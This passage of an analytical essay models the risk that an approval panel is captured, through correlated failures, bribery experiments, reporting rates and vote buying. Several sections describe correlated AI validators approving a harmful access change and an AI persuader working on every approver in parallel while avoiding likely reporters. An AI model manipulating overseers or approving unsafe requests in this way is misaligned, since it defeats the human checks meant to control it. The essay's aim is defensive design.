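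| Chance that a member is captured | Members needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 30% | 31 |
| 40% | about 130 |
| 45% | about 540 |

The growth follows from a standard bound that Gaži and colleagues use. In a committee of n members, the chance that the captured share exceeds its expected value by at least ε is at most e^(−2ε²n). If the gap between q and the threshold halves, the committee must be about four times as large to keep the same bound.

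Blockchain designers face this problem on a much larger scale. *Blockene* (Satija, Mehra and colleagues, 2020) describes a blockchain that runs on smartphones and draws a new committee for every block of transactions. At least two thirds of each committee must be good, and the designers accept only about a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

| Corrupt participants | Gap to one third | Average committee size | Size predicted from the first row |
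|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.3 points | 820 | 820 |
| 25% | 8.3 points | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 30% | 3.3 points | 14,000 | 13,100 |

The last column applies the rule that committee size grows with the inverse square of the gap, and it comes close to the designers' own figures. Near the threshold, even a small rise in the share of bad members requires a noticeably larger committee. Each phone reads its data from 25 servers, and the designers count an honest phone as bad if all 25 are dishonest. The table assumes that 80% of servers are dishonest, in which case this happens to about 0.4% of honest phones. If 75% of servers are dishonest, it happens to 0.08%. The share of bad members is then about a fifth of a percentage point lower, and the committee needed at 30% corruption shrinks from 14,000 to 12,000.

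Gaži and colleagues reduce committee size by guaranteeing seats to participants with large stakes and filling only the remaining seats by lot. In their example of a 30-seat committee, one participant owns a third of the stake and many small holders own the rest. The large holder is guaranteed ten seats. An attacker who can corrupt a third of the stake does best to corrupt half of the small holders, and must then win 15 of the 20 remaining seats to control half the committee. The attacker's chance of success is about 2%, compared with 4% if the lottery fills every seat.

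The savings are larger with real stake distributions. On Ethereum's, 273 seats chosen this way are as safe as 1,000 drawn independently, where failure means that corrupt members exceed their expected share by ten percentage points. If votes can carry different weights, 74 seats are enough. The method needs some participants who hold at least about 1/n of the stake, so it doesn't work for approvers with one vote each. A company could guarantee its head of security a seat, but the attacker would then know one name in advance.

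Reserving seats for departments is a closer equivalent. Suppose the pool of 100 consists of five departments of 20, and the company draws one approver from each. If all ten captured people work in the same department, they can fill at most one seat, whereas an ordinary draw gives them a 0.66% chance of filling three. But if two people are captured in every department, the risk rises slightly, to 0.86%. The rule therefore helps only when the attacker's recruits are concentrated in a few departments, as they might be if he recruits friends within one team.

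Designers of blockchains with several committees usually estimate the total risk by multiplying one committee's risk by the number of committees. Mozeika, Jalalzai and Pawlowski (2023), in *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost*, derive exact formulas and tighter bounds, which allow smaller committees at the same risk. Their formulas still assume that corrupt participants are assigned to committees at random.

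### When one cause captures everyone

Suppose a forged emergency order would convince any approver who sees it. It doesn't matter then whether the company asks three people or 30. A common cause like this needs only a simple addition to the model. Let γ be the chance that it captures the whole panel. Otherwise, each member is captured independently with probability q. If everyone must approve, the risk is

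γ + (1 − γ)qⁿ

For γ = 1% and q = 0.1, this gives:

| Approvers | Chance of panel capture | Reduction from the last approver added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | |
| 2 | 1.99% | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 1.10% | 0.89 points |
| 4 | 1.01% | 0.09 points |

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but γ stays the same, so adding approvers cannot bring the risk below 1%. Majority panels have the same floor but approach it more slowly. With the same γ and q, the risk is 1.85% for three of five, 1.27% for four of seven and 1.09% for five of nine.

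According to the formula, adding one approver to a panel of n lowers the risk by (1 − γ)(1 − q)qⁿ, so the company should add the approver only if this reduction, multiplied by the loss from a captured panel, exceeds the approver's cost. Suppose the percentages in the table are yearly risks, a captured panel would cost the company $1 billion, and each approver costs $200,000 a year. The fourth approver would reduce the expected loss by about $890,000 a year and the fifth by only about $89,000, so the company should stop at four.

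If the costs are unclear, the company can stop once the independent part of the risk is less than a tenth of the floor. This happens when

n ≥ ln(0.1γ/(1 − γ)) / ln q

When γ = 1%, adding approvers stops helping much after three if q = 0.1 and after six if q = 0.3. When γ = 0.1% and q = 0.1, it stops helping much after four. Beyond that point, the company gains far more by reducing γ. With three approvers and q = 0.1, halving γ from 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk from 1.10% to 0.60%, which no number of extra approvers could do.

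The common cause also undoes much of the benefit of random drawing. In the running example, keeping the panel's names secret lowered the risk from 16.3% to 0.019%, a factor of about 840. If we add a 1% chance of a deception that works on whoever serves, the risks become 17.1% and 1.02%, and the factor falls to 17. For example, the attacker could put a false entry in the software that displays requests, without knowing the approvers' names or using any of its ten approaches.

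Reliability engineers use nearly the same calculation, called the beta-factor model, for backup equipment such as pumps that share a power supply. The factor β is the fraction of one component's failures that come from a cause that disables every component. In our example, a single approver is captured 10.9% of the time, including 1% from the common cause, so β is about 0.09. The common cause therefore accounts for only about one in 11 captures of a single approver, but almost all of the risk to a panel of four.

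### Copies of an AI approver

Adding approvers is cheapest when they are AI models, but He and Yu (2026) explain in *The Honest Quorum Problem* why this may achieve very little. They describe several AI validators that receive the same request to expand an account's access from reading data to changing it. Each validator follows the voting rules and signs its own decision, yet enough of them approve the change even though it breaks a security rule. He and Yu call such a group "honest" because its members obey the protocol, even though they are wrong.

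They prove a version of the floor on the chance of a wrong approval. If some hidden event makes every copy of a model approve the same harmful request, and there are enough copies to meet the threshold, the request passes whenever the event happens. The chance of a wrong approval is therefore at least the chance of the event, no matter how many copies are added. The proof would also apply to human approvers who all trust the same forged document.

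An example with invented numbers shows how the floor can leave a company with no workable threshold. The attacker controls one of seven validators. If the other six are copies of one model, up to five of them may approve the same harmful request, and up to two may fail to approve a good one. With the attacker's approval, the harmful request could get six approvals, so the threshold must be seven, but a good request might get only four. If the six are a mixture of models, He and Yu suppose that at most two approve the harmful request and at most one fails to approve the good one. The harmful request then gets at most three approvals and the good one at least five, so a threshold of five works.

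Using models from different companies as validators doesn't guarantee this improvement, because they may share training data, tools or sources of evidence. He and Yu cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program sometimes failed together. He and Yu therefore count diversity as a benefit only if tests show that it makes it rarer for many validators to be wrong at once.

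Measuring the floor with such tests takes many trials. If a company runs 300 realistic attacks on its panel and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 1%, but only for attacks like those it tried. According to He and Yu, a few hundred examples can't support a claim of one failure in a million.

### Correlation without a single cause

A common cause that captures every approver is an extreme case. More often, an attack might work better on some days than on others. A convincing story raises every approver's chance of giving in, but some may still refuse. The beta-binomial model describes this by drawing one value of q for the whole panel from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and then treating the members as independent given that value.

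If the distribution has parameters a and b, the average chance of capture is a/(a + b) and the correlation between any two members is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that all n members are captured is

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

An average capture probability of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1 between approvers correspond to a = 0.9 and b = 8.1. If five approvers must agree, the chance that all five are captured is then 0.061%, about 60 times what it would be if they were independent. The chance of capturing the next member rises with each capture, because each one is evidence that the attack is a good one. After four captures, the chance of capturing the fifth member is 4.9/13, or 38%.

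He and Yu point out that correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails. We can check this with a common-cause model that has the same average and correlation, which requires γ = 1.1% and q = 0.09. The two models give the same failure rates for panels of one or two approvers, but different rates for larger panels.

| Approvers, all needed | Independent | Beta-binomial | Common cause |
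|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.50% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.061% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.0017% | 1.1% |

A company that tests its approvers in pairs therefore can't tell whether ten of them give it a risk of one in 60,000 or one in 90. It has to test whole panels, or at least look for attacks that might work on every approver.

In the beta-binomial model, a majority panel's risk of capture can also have a lower limit, however many members are added. If the attacker has an average chance of 0.3 of winning over each member, and the correlation between members is 0.1, the risk is 20.6% for a panel of five and 13.7% for a panel of 21. If members were independent, those risks would be 16.3% and 2.6%. Even a very large panel would be captured 10% of the time, because one attack in ten is good enough to win over more than half of the people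 it reaches.

### Why one persuader may be worse than several

An attack by a single AI system would probably make approvers' failures more correlated than an attack by several human recruiters. Suppose one recruiter in ten is brilliant and succeeds 82% of the time, while the other nine succeed 2% of the time, for an average of 10%. If three different recruiters each work on one approver, the chance that they capture all three is 0.1%. If one recruiter works on all three, the chance is 5.5%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the recruiter is a brilliant one.

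A human organisation rarely has one person who can befriend the whole panel, so it tends to mix strong and weak recruiters. An AI system that talks to the whole panel brings the same skill to every conversation. If it finds an argument that works on one approver, it can immediately try that argument on the others. It can also keep its stories consistent, so that approvers who compare what they were told seem to confirm each other.

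The approvers' own tools could have the same effect. If all five read requests through one AI assistant, a misleading summary reaches all of them, even if they never speak to the attacker. A company can reduce this risk by giving approvers the original evidence and having each of them check it through a separate channel.

An AI might instead tailor a different argument to each person, so that one bad argument doesn't spoil the whole attempt. That would weaken one source of correlation, but every conversation would still depend on the AI's general skill at tailoring. We also don't have a measured correlation to put into the formula. A red team could estimate one by having the same system try to persuade several volunteers and checking whether its successes cluster.

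### Do people take less care in larger groups?

The calculations so far hold q constant as the panel grows, but an approver who knows that four others will check a request may read it less carefully. Scott Sagan raised a similar concern in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities, and Sagan asked whether more guards might produce less security.

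Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. Shirking means that people do less because they expect others to do the work. Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because the backups make a system feel safe. For example, a company might allow more dangerous requests because its panel is larger. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses.

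Guards differ from approvers because one armed insider may be able to do serious harm alone. The threshold is therefore one, and every extra guard raises the chance that the attacker has someone inside. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of working for the attacker, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% with ten guards and 18% with 20. Approvers who need each other's consent don't have this problem, but they can still shirk.

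Shirking can cancel the benefit of a larger panel. If one approver is captured 10% of the time (q = 0.1), requiring two to agree is worse only if q rises above 0.32 for each of them, more than three times its original value. For larger panels, a smaller increase is enough. Replacing a three-of-five panel with a five-of-nine panel makes things worse if q rises from 0.1 to just above 0.165. After enlarging a panel, a company should therefore check that approvers still read requests properly, for example by inserting harmless test requests that they should refuse.

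### Two officials in the laboratory

Anti-corruption guidelines often recommend the four-eyes principle, under which two people must approve a decision. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* uses it as one of six examples in a study of anti-corruption practices, some of which critics call costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. Several economists have tested the principle with versions of the bribery game that Abbink used to study staff rotation.

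Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, recruited 192 participants at the University of Munich. They played ten rounds of a game much like Abbink's, in which clients could offer officials bribes of up to 12 units, which tripled if the official accepted. Returning the favour cost the official four units, gave the client 16 and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders.

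In some groups, two officials had to decide together whether to accept a bribe and whether to return the favour. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they had not agreed by then, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

| Officials | Successful corrupt deals | Average bribe offered (units) |
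|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 3.2 |
| Two, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 3.6 |
| Two, sharing the tripled bribe | 42% | 4.2 |

If two officials had decided independently and behaved like the single ones, only about 6% of deals would have succeeded. Correlation alone can't explain the difference, because even two people who always make the same choice agree to a corrupt deal no more often than one of them would alone. Working in pairs must therefore have made the officials more willing to return the favour. Clients also offered pairs who shared a bribe only about 30% more than they offered one official.

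Schikora attributes this to pairs being better at seeing how to earn money over ten rounds. An official who kept a bribe without doing the favour gained four units immediately but might receive no more bribes. In the pairs' messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for others. Pairs were especially likely to cooperate after large bribes, but slightly less likely than single officials to do so after small ones. Since the same people stayed together throughout, the result may not apply to a rotating panel or to an attacker who needs only one approval.

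*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found more corruption when groups made the decisions, among both those who offered bribes and those who received them. The members of each three-person group could talk to one another and had to agree on each decision. The 504 participants recorded in *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015) were students at universities in Germany and China.

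Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch reached a different result. According to *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), they required two potential bribers to agree to pay, without letting them communicate. Bribes fell when participants played repeatedly, but the rule made no difference in a single round. This is weak evidence about approvers, since the rule applied to the people offering the bribe.

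Horten, then a student at the University of Passau, suspected that communication explained the conflicting results, and tested this with 177 people who received snacks for taking part. One player could offer two officials a bribe, which worked only if both accepted. Players met new partners in each of five rounds. The officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding in half of the experiment, and had no contact in the other half.

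| | No contact | 30-second chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Bribes that both officials refused | 25% | 38% |

Without contact, the officials behaved almost exactly as the independent model predicts, which is that two people who each accept half the time will both accept 25% of the time. The chat barely changed how often each person accepted, but it made their choices more likely to match. Calculated from Horten's figures, the correlation between their choices was about zero without contact and almost 0.6 with it. In the beta-binomial model, five approvers with this higher correlation and an average acceptance rate of 50% would all accept 29% of the time, compared with 3% if they chose independently.

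The evidence is limited. The experiment covered only 178 bribes, and the statistical test treated them as independent observations even though the same people made several decisions. Horten's results also conflict with Schikora's on an important point, because communication in Passau didn't make individual officials more corrupt. This may be because accepting a bribe paid off immediately in Horten's game, whereas Schikora's officials had to work out that an expensive favour would bring later bribes. Horten's experiment had no group with a single official, so it doesn't show whether two officials are safer than one.

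Both experiments still suggest that a company shouldn't let approvers settle a request in conversation before they vote. *Similarity increases collaborative cheating* (Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues, 2020) gives a further reason to avoid panels of close colleagues with similar backgrounds. But the officials in the bribery games knew what they were agreeing to. Approvers who are being deceived may need to talk, because one of them might notice that the attacker has told two people different stories. A company can get the benefits of both private voting and discussion by having each approver record a private vote first and letting any refusal stop the request until the panel has discussed it. The discussion can turn an approval into a refusal, but a refusal should become an approval only if the requester supplies new evidence that each approver checks separately.

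## How much does it matter that approached approvers may report the attempt?

Reporting matters a great deal when an attacker must approach many people, but fairly little when it already knows which five it needs. The calculations so far have assumed a report rate r of zero. Now suppose each attempt ends in capture with probability p, a report with probability r, or a silent refusal with probability 1 − p − r, and that the first report ends the attack.

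### The race between captures and reports

An attacker with plenty of people left to approach loses nothing from a silent refusal, because it can simply move on. Only captures and reports matter, and the next of these is a capture with probability p/(p + r). To see why, let s be the chance of a silent refusal. The capture may come at once, after one silent refusal, after two, and so on, and p + sp + s²p + … adds up to p/(1 − s), which is p/(p + r). The attacker needs this to happen k times in a row, so its chance of k captures before the first report is

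(p/(p + r))ᵏ

Suppose each approached person has a chance p of being captured and a chance r of reporting the attempt. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.1, an attacker who needs three captures makes them before anyone reports 42% of the time. With r = 0.3, this falls to 12.5%. The chance of success depends only on the ratio of p to r, so an attacker who captures 3% of people while 1% report it also has a 42% chance, but needs ten times as many people to approach.

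Silent refusals count again when targets can run out. If the attacker approaches the members of a known panel one at a time and stops at the k-th capture, its chance is

sum, for t from k to n, of C(t − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ × sᵗ⁻ᵏ

Here t is the attempt that makes the last capture needed. For the three-of-five panel, the attacker's chance of success is 13.4% with r = 0.1 and 8.5% with r = 0.3, compared with 16.3% when nobody reports. Reporting helps so little because the attacker usually runs out of people to approach even when nobody reports. An attacker that approaches all five at once does slightly worse (12.4% and 6.2%), because it can't stop after three captures and so gives everyone a chance to report.

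Whether a company should add an approver or encourage reporting therefore depends on how many targets the attacker has. If targets are plentiful, requiring a fourth approval lowers the attacker's chance of success from 42% to 32%, and raising the report rate from 10% to 14% does the same. On a known panel of five, requiring a fourth approval cuts that chance from 13.4% to 2.8%. Reporting alone would match that only if nearly everyone who refuses reported the attempt.

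### Reporting and the random draw

Random drawing forces the attacker to approach many people, which is when reporting works best. An attacker who wants a 16% chance of capturing the panel in a single draw from the pool of 100 must capture about 30 people. With r = 0.1, it captures that many without being reported only about 0.02% of the time.

The attacker could settle for capturing fewer approvers. The next table assumes that the attacker decides in advance how many people to approach, and that any report before the draw ends the attack.

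| People approached before the draw | Chance of panel capture, nobody reports | Chance of panel capture, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019% | 0.009% |
| 28 | 0.49% | 0.034% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 0.018% |
| 100 | 16.3% | 0.0006% |

Every extra approach raises the attacker's chance of success if nobody reports, but when approvers may report, that chance peaks at 28 approaches and then falls. The attacker can do slightly better by continuing until it has captured 11 people, but its chance is still only 0.038%, or about one in 2,600, and a larger budget doesn't raise it.

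Reporting also makes mass persuasion less attractive to the attacker. If reports are ignored, a mass message that persuades just 2.7% of the pool does as well as ten careful attempts. But if each recipient has a 5% chance of reporting the message, the chance that nobody does is 0.6%. Ten careful attempts have a 35% chance of going unreported, even if each person approached has a 10% chance of reporting.

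### How often do people report?

The best data come from simulated phishing, in which an organisation sends its own staff fake malicious emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 such emails, which a large research university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked the link in 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6% of them.

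If a click counts as a capture, these rates give the attacker a 33% chance of three captures before the first report. But a click may do no harm. Where the researchers could record whether people went on to submit a password, 3.0% did, which lowers the attacker's chance to 4%. Both chances are rough because some people clicked and then reported. The many employees who never opened the email count as silent refusals and don't affect the ratio of captures to reports.

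Report rates also vary between people. Employees who had reported one simulated email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. This variation helps an attacker who can spot the likely reporters, but not one who picks targets blindly, for whom only the average matters. Suppose a fifth of the pool reports 42% of approaches and the rest report 2%. The average is still 10%, but an attacker who avoids the first group has an 82% chance of three captures, compared with 42% for one who picks blindly.

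Employees in other workplaces report more. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month experiment at a large company, frequent computer users reported 22% of simulated phishing emails, and other groups reported 8–10%. Reporting didn't decline over time, and employees who received positive feedback reported more. DomainTools, a security company, quotes Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which recently trained users reported about 21% of phishing emails, against a base rate of 5%. With p = 0.3, raising the reporting rate from 5% to 21% would cut the attacker's chance from 63% to 20%. But the recently trained users may have differed from the others in other ways, so training alone might not achieve the full reduction.

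None of this measures r for slow personal persuasion. A phishing email comes from a stranger, and an employee can often report it with one click. Someone who reports a friend of six months has to explain the friendship and may have to admit to small favours. On the other hand, a vetted approver who is asked to help release a model's weights knows the request is serious. Ucar (2026) notes in *2026 Verizon DBIR* that Verizon separates phishing from pretexting, in which the attacker manipulates someone in a live conversation, and that the two need different defences. The true r for a patient recruiter could be well above or well below the phishing figures.

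### When one report isn't enough

A security team may dismiss the first report as a misunderstanding. Suppose it acts only after j reports. The attacker now wins if it makes its k-th capture after at most j − 1 reports. If i reports come first, they can fall among the first k − 1 captures in C(k − 1 + i, i) different orders. Writing a for p/(p + r), the attacker's chance is

sum, for i from 0 to j − 1, of C(k − 1 + i, i) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁱ

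| Reports needed | 3 captures, r = 0.1 | 3 captures, r = 0.3 | 30 captures, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 12.5% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 74% | 31% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 0.67% |

If defenders wait for a second report before acting, they lose much of their protection against an attacker who needs only three people. An attacker who needs 30 still almost always fails, because it can expect about ten reports.

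If the team instead ignores each report with some fixed probability, r falls by that proportion. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) uses a laboratory game with this feature, in which a monitor can pay to report a bribe attempt, but the report has only a 50% chance of getting the briber fined. Halving r from 0.1 to 0.05 this way would raise the attacker's chance of three captures from 42% to 63%.

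False alarms are the usual reason for ignoring reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) found in an experiment that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports, but that unfounded claims made prosecutors less willing to investigate. A company with a small pool can probably check every report. In *Phishing in Organizations*, over 21,000 employees sent in 7,191 emails that weren't part of the exercise, and 82% of these were harmless or spam. At that rate, a pool of 100 approvers would produce about 27 reports a year.

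Reports can also come too late. If the attacker can make two more attempts before anyone acts on the first report, its chance of three captures rises from 42% to 51%. With ten more attempts, it rises to 87%. The attacker in the running example makes an attempt about every five weeks, so it would need a delay of about ten weeks to make two more, but an AI system that holds its conversations in parallel could make ten in an afternoon.

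In the phishing experiment, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. If approvers reported at that speed, with r = 0.1, and an attacker messaged all 100 at once and needed half an hour, the chance of at least one report in that time would still be 95–98%. A known panel of five is again much harder to protect, because the chance of a report within half an hour is only about 14–18%. The company can give slower reports time to arrive by waiting a day between the last approval and the action.

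### Attempts that don't look like attempts

Approvers can report only the attempts they notice. An approver who refuses a forged order because the paperwork is incomplete may never realise that anyone attacked them. A recruiter can spend months on ordinary friendship before asking for anything, and drop the target if they seem unpromising.

Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech*, model this kind of caution with a driver who considers bribing a police officer. Suppose the bribe costs $50, the ticket $200 and an arrest for bribery the equivalent of $5,000 (the amounts are invented). Openly offering a bribe costs less on average than taking the ticket only if fewer than 3% of officers are honest. The driver can instead suggest that they settle the matter here. Both kinds of officer understand the hint, but a corrupt one accepts, while an honest one can't prove that the driver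 offered a bribe and just writes the ticket. The hint therefore costs the driver less on average than saying nothing, however rare corrupt officers are. Pinker and colleagues add that a speaker can make increasingly direct remarks and watch how the listener reacts to each.

By sounding people out before asking for anything, the attacker can avoid asking those who would report it, and they then count as silent refusals. If this identifies four in five would-be reporters, r falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and the chance of three captures rises from 42% to 82%. The attacker may also lose some people it could have captured, but even if it loses half of them, the chance of three captures is still 69%. Sounding people out helps whenever it removes a larger share of the reporters than of the potential captures.

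The honest officer in the model holds back because a failed arrest does harm. A company can look into a strange conversation without meeting a court's standard of proof, so it can ask approvers to report hints as well as offers. Two vague reports about the same new acquaintance might be enough to expose a careful recruiter.

### Captured people who confess

A captured approver may still report the attempt. In *Phishing in Organizations*, 6% of the untrained employees who fell for a simulated email reported it immediately. If 6% of captured approvers did the same, p would fall from 0.3 to 0.282 and r would rise from 0.1 to 0.118, which would lower the attacker's chance of three captures from 42% to 35%.

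Confessions do more harm to an attacker who captures people in the pool and then waits for a lucky draw. With ten captured people and weekly panels, the wait is 2.9 years on average. If each captured person has a 10% chance of confessing per year, there is about one confession a year, and the attacker gets a captured panel before the first confession only about 26% of the time.

There is one well-known attempt to estimate such a rate. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each of N conspirators has the same small chance x of leaking the secret in a year. The chance of exposure within t years is then

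1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − x)ᴺ

Grimes estimated x from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mass surveillance of internet users (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
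| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Even at the highest of these rates, ten captured approvers would leak about once in 400 years. The model was built to show that secrets involving many thousands of people can't last, and it implies that small groups are almost perfectly safe from leaks.

The estimates are too weak to rely on, however. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are too few, that none involves a group of 10 or 20 people, and that secrets nobody has exposed are missing. Leaving out those secrets makes leaks look too common, while the head counts make them look too rare. The PRISM figure is the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins suggests the real number might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 30 people knew, the leak rate per person would be a thousand times higher,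 and ten captured approvers would have about a 4% chance of a leak each year. Grimes concedes that using only exposed cases may bias the estimates but expects the cautiously high head counts to outweigh this. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, rejects the whole argument and maintains that some types of conspiracy don't tend to fail.

The model also has mathematical problems. Robbins pointed out an error in how it handles a shrinking group, and Grimes fixed it in *Correction* (2016) without changing the conclusions. Another oddity remains in the later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, where φ is a probability and so can't exceed 1. This limit makes no difference for a handful of approvers, but it means that even a secret shared by everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

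More importantly, Grimes counts leaks by people already inside a conspiracy, so the model doesn't estimate r, the chance that someone reports an approach. It could at best supply the confession rate. The FBI case is still a useful warning that reports can be ignored, as were the hundreds of letters Frederic Whitehurst wrote to his superiors about the faulty tests over about five years.

A company's rules can influence both reports and confessions. In a laboratory experiment by Schmolke and Utikal (2016, *Whistleblowing*), people reported misconduct more often when they faced a fine for silence, when they could earn a reward, and even when they were simply told to report. These effects may differ in size for an approver who has to turn in a friend, but an instruction to report is easy to try.

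Punishing people who come forward can backfire. *Bringing good and bad Whistle-blowers to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that when briber and official faced equal punishment, the chance to blow the whistle reduced the impact of corruption but made corrupt relationships more stable. This may be because each side can threaten to expose the other. Leniency for the official removed the stabilising effect. A captured approver who expects to lose their job has a similar reason to stay silent, so a company that wants confessions should promise leniency to anyone who comes forward before the vote.

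Rewards for reporting need more care. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) describes a way for a group to produce random numbers jointly, in which a participant who gathers enough secret shares through collusion can claim a reward for informing. The informant can send the money to any account, so fellow colluders can't make them promise in advance to give it up. *ETHTID* (2021), a related design, warns that such rewards could tempt members to collude to frame an innocent colleague. An attacker targeting a panel of people might frame an honest approver even without wanting the reward, because the approver's replacement may be someone the attacker has already captured. The company should therefore investigate the accuser as well as the accused, and pause the request until it has finished.

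## Can an attacker win a panel for less than the price of its votes?

In theory, an attacker can, sometimes for almost nothing. In the earlier models, the attacker pays separately for each capture, so three approvers cost three times as much as one. Economists who study vote buying dispute this, because the price of a vote depends on what the voter expects everyone else to do. An approver who dislikes a request but expects it to pass anyway loses little by taking a small bribe. If all five approvers expect the others to accept bribes, none of them is pivotal, meaning that no single vote decides the result.

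### Why three bribes can cost less than two

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, start with a committee of three that needs two votes to pass a proposal. Each member would suffer a loss if it passed. The loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that member knows it. The attacker publicly offers a bribe for each vote in favour, and a member accepts if

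bribe > loss × chance of being pivotal

If the attacker bribes only two members, each is pivotal whenever the other accepts. To be certain of winning, it must therefore offer each of them a bribe equal to the largest possible loss, which costs 2 in total.

Now suppose the attacker bribes all three members, and everyone with a loss below some cutoff v accepts. A member is pivotal if exactly one of the other two accepts, which has probability 2v(1 − v). A member at the cutoff is indifferent, so the bribe must equal v × 2v(1 − v), which never exceeds 8/27, or about 0.30. If the bribe is any higher, no cutoff satisfies this equation and everyone accepts. The attacker pays three bribes of about 8/27, or 0.89 in total, which is less than half the price of bribing two members.

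Smaller bribes allow several equilibria. With a bribe of 0.2, for example, there are three:

| Who accepts | Chance of being pivotal | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a loss below 0.41 | 48% | 37% |
| Members with a loss below 0.87 | 23% | 95% |
| Everyone | 0% | 100% |

Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume that members coordinate on the equilibrium in which the proposal is least likely to pass, so their result doesn't rely on the last equilibrium, which exists however small the bribe is. A bribe of 8/27 is enough even under this assumption. Suppose the bribe is 0.3, just above 8/27. Anyone with a loss below 0.3 accepts even if certain to be pivotal. Each member knows this about the others, and so expects to be pivotal at most 70% of the time. Anyone with a loss below 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, therefore accepts too. This lowers the chance of being pivotal to at most 57%,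 and the argument repeats until everyone accepts.

For a threshold of k, they prove that the cheapest plan bribes at least 1.5k − 1 members, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. A three-of-five panel would receive at least four bribes. When losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attacker should bribe everyone, at a total cost of

n × C(n − 1, k − 1) × (k/n)ᵏ × (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The next table compares this with the full price of k votes. The last column covers members who vote in turn and see the earlier votes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find a cost of n/(n − k + 1) in this case.

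| Panel | Full price of k votes | Everyone votes at once | Members vote in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1.04 | 1.67 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 1.30 | 1.8 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 1.64 | 2.5 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Requiring five of nine approvals instead of three of five raises the attacker's cost by only a quarter, because each member of a larger panel is less likely to be pivotal. Requiring all members of the five-member panel to approve raises it almost fivefold, because an approver who expects the other four to accept knows that their own vote is decisive.

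An attacker who makes its offers privately would struggle to get this discount. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that the price then returns to the full 3 for a three-of-five panel, because each approver realises the attacker could save money by bribing only three people and so doesn't believe it has bribed five. The attacker also has to offer the full price if it pays only when the request goes through, because a pivotal member who refuses then forfeits the money as well as preventing the harm.

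The cheap plan also requires members to be unsure of one another's preferences. If all three members of the small committee are known to have a loss of 0.5, the attacker can do no better than pay two of them 0.5 each. The plan also involves more approaches, which makes a report more likely. If each approach has a 10% chance of being reported, the chance that nobody reports is 73% for three approaches and 59% for five.

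### Offers that depend on the other votes

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an attacker can pay even less if it can reward pivotal votes differently. Dal Bó's 2004 working paper describes a developer who wants to buy a green area from three neighbours on terms that are terrible for them. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote is pivotal.

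Suppose each member would lose $1 million if a harmful request passed with two of three votes, and the attacker offers $100 in place of the penny. A member's outcomes are:

| Other members who approve | If this member refuses | If this member approves |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$100 |
| One | $0 | +$100, after $1 million in compensation |
| Both | −$1,000,000 | −$999,900 |

Approving is $100 better in every row, so all three approve. None of the votes is then pivotal, and the attacker pays $300 for a result that costs the members $3 million. They would all be better off if they all refused, but agreeing to refuse doesn't help unless the agreement is binding, because each member still gains by approving. The attacker can also make the offers privately, since a member doesn't need to know what anyone else was offered.

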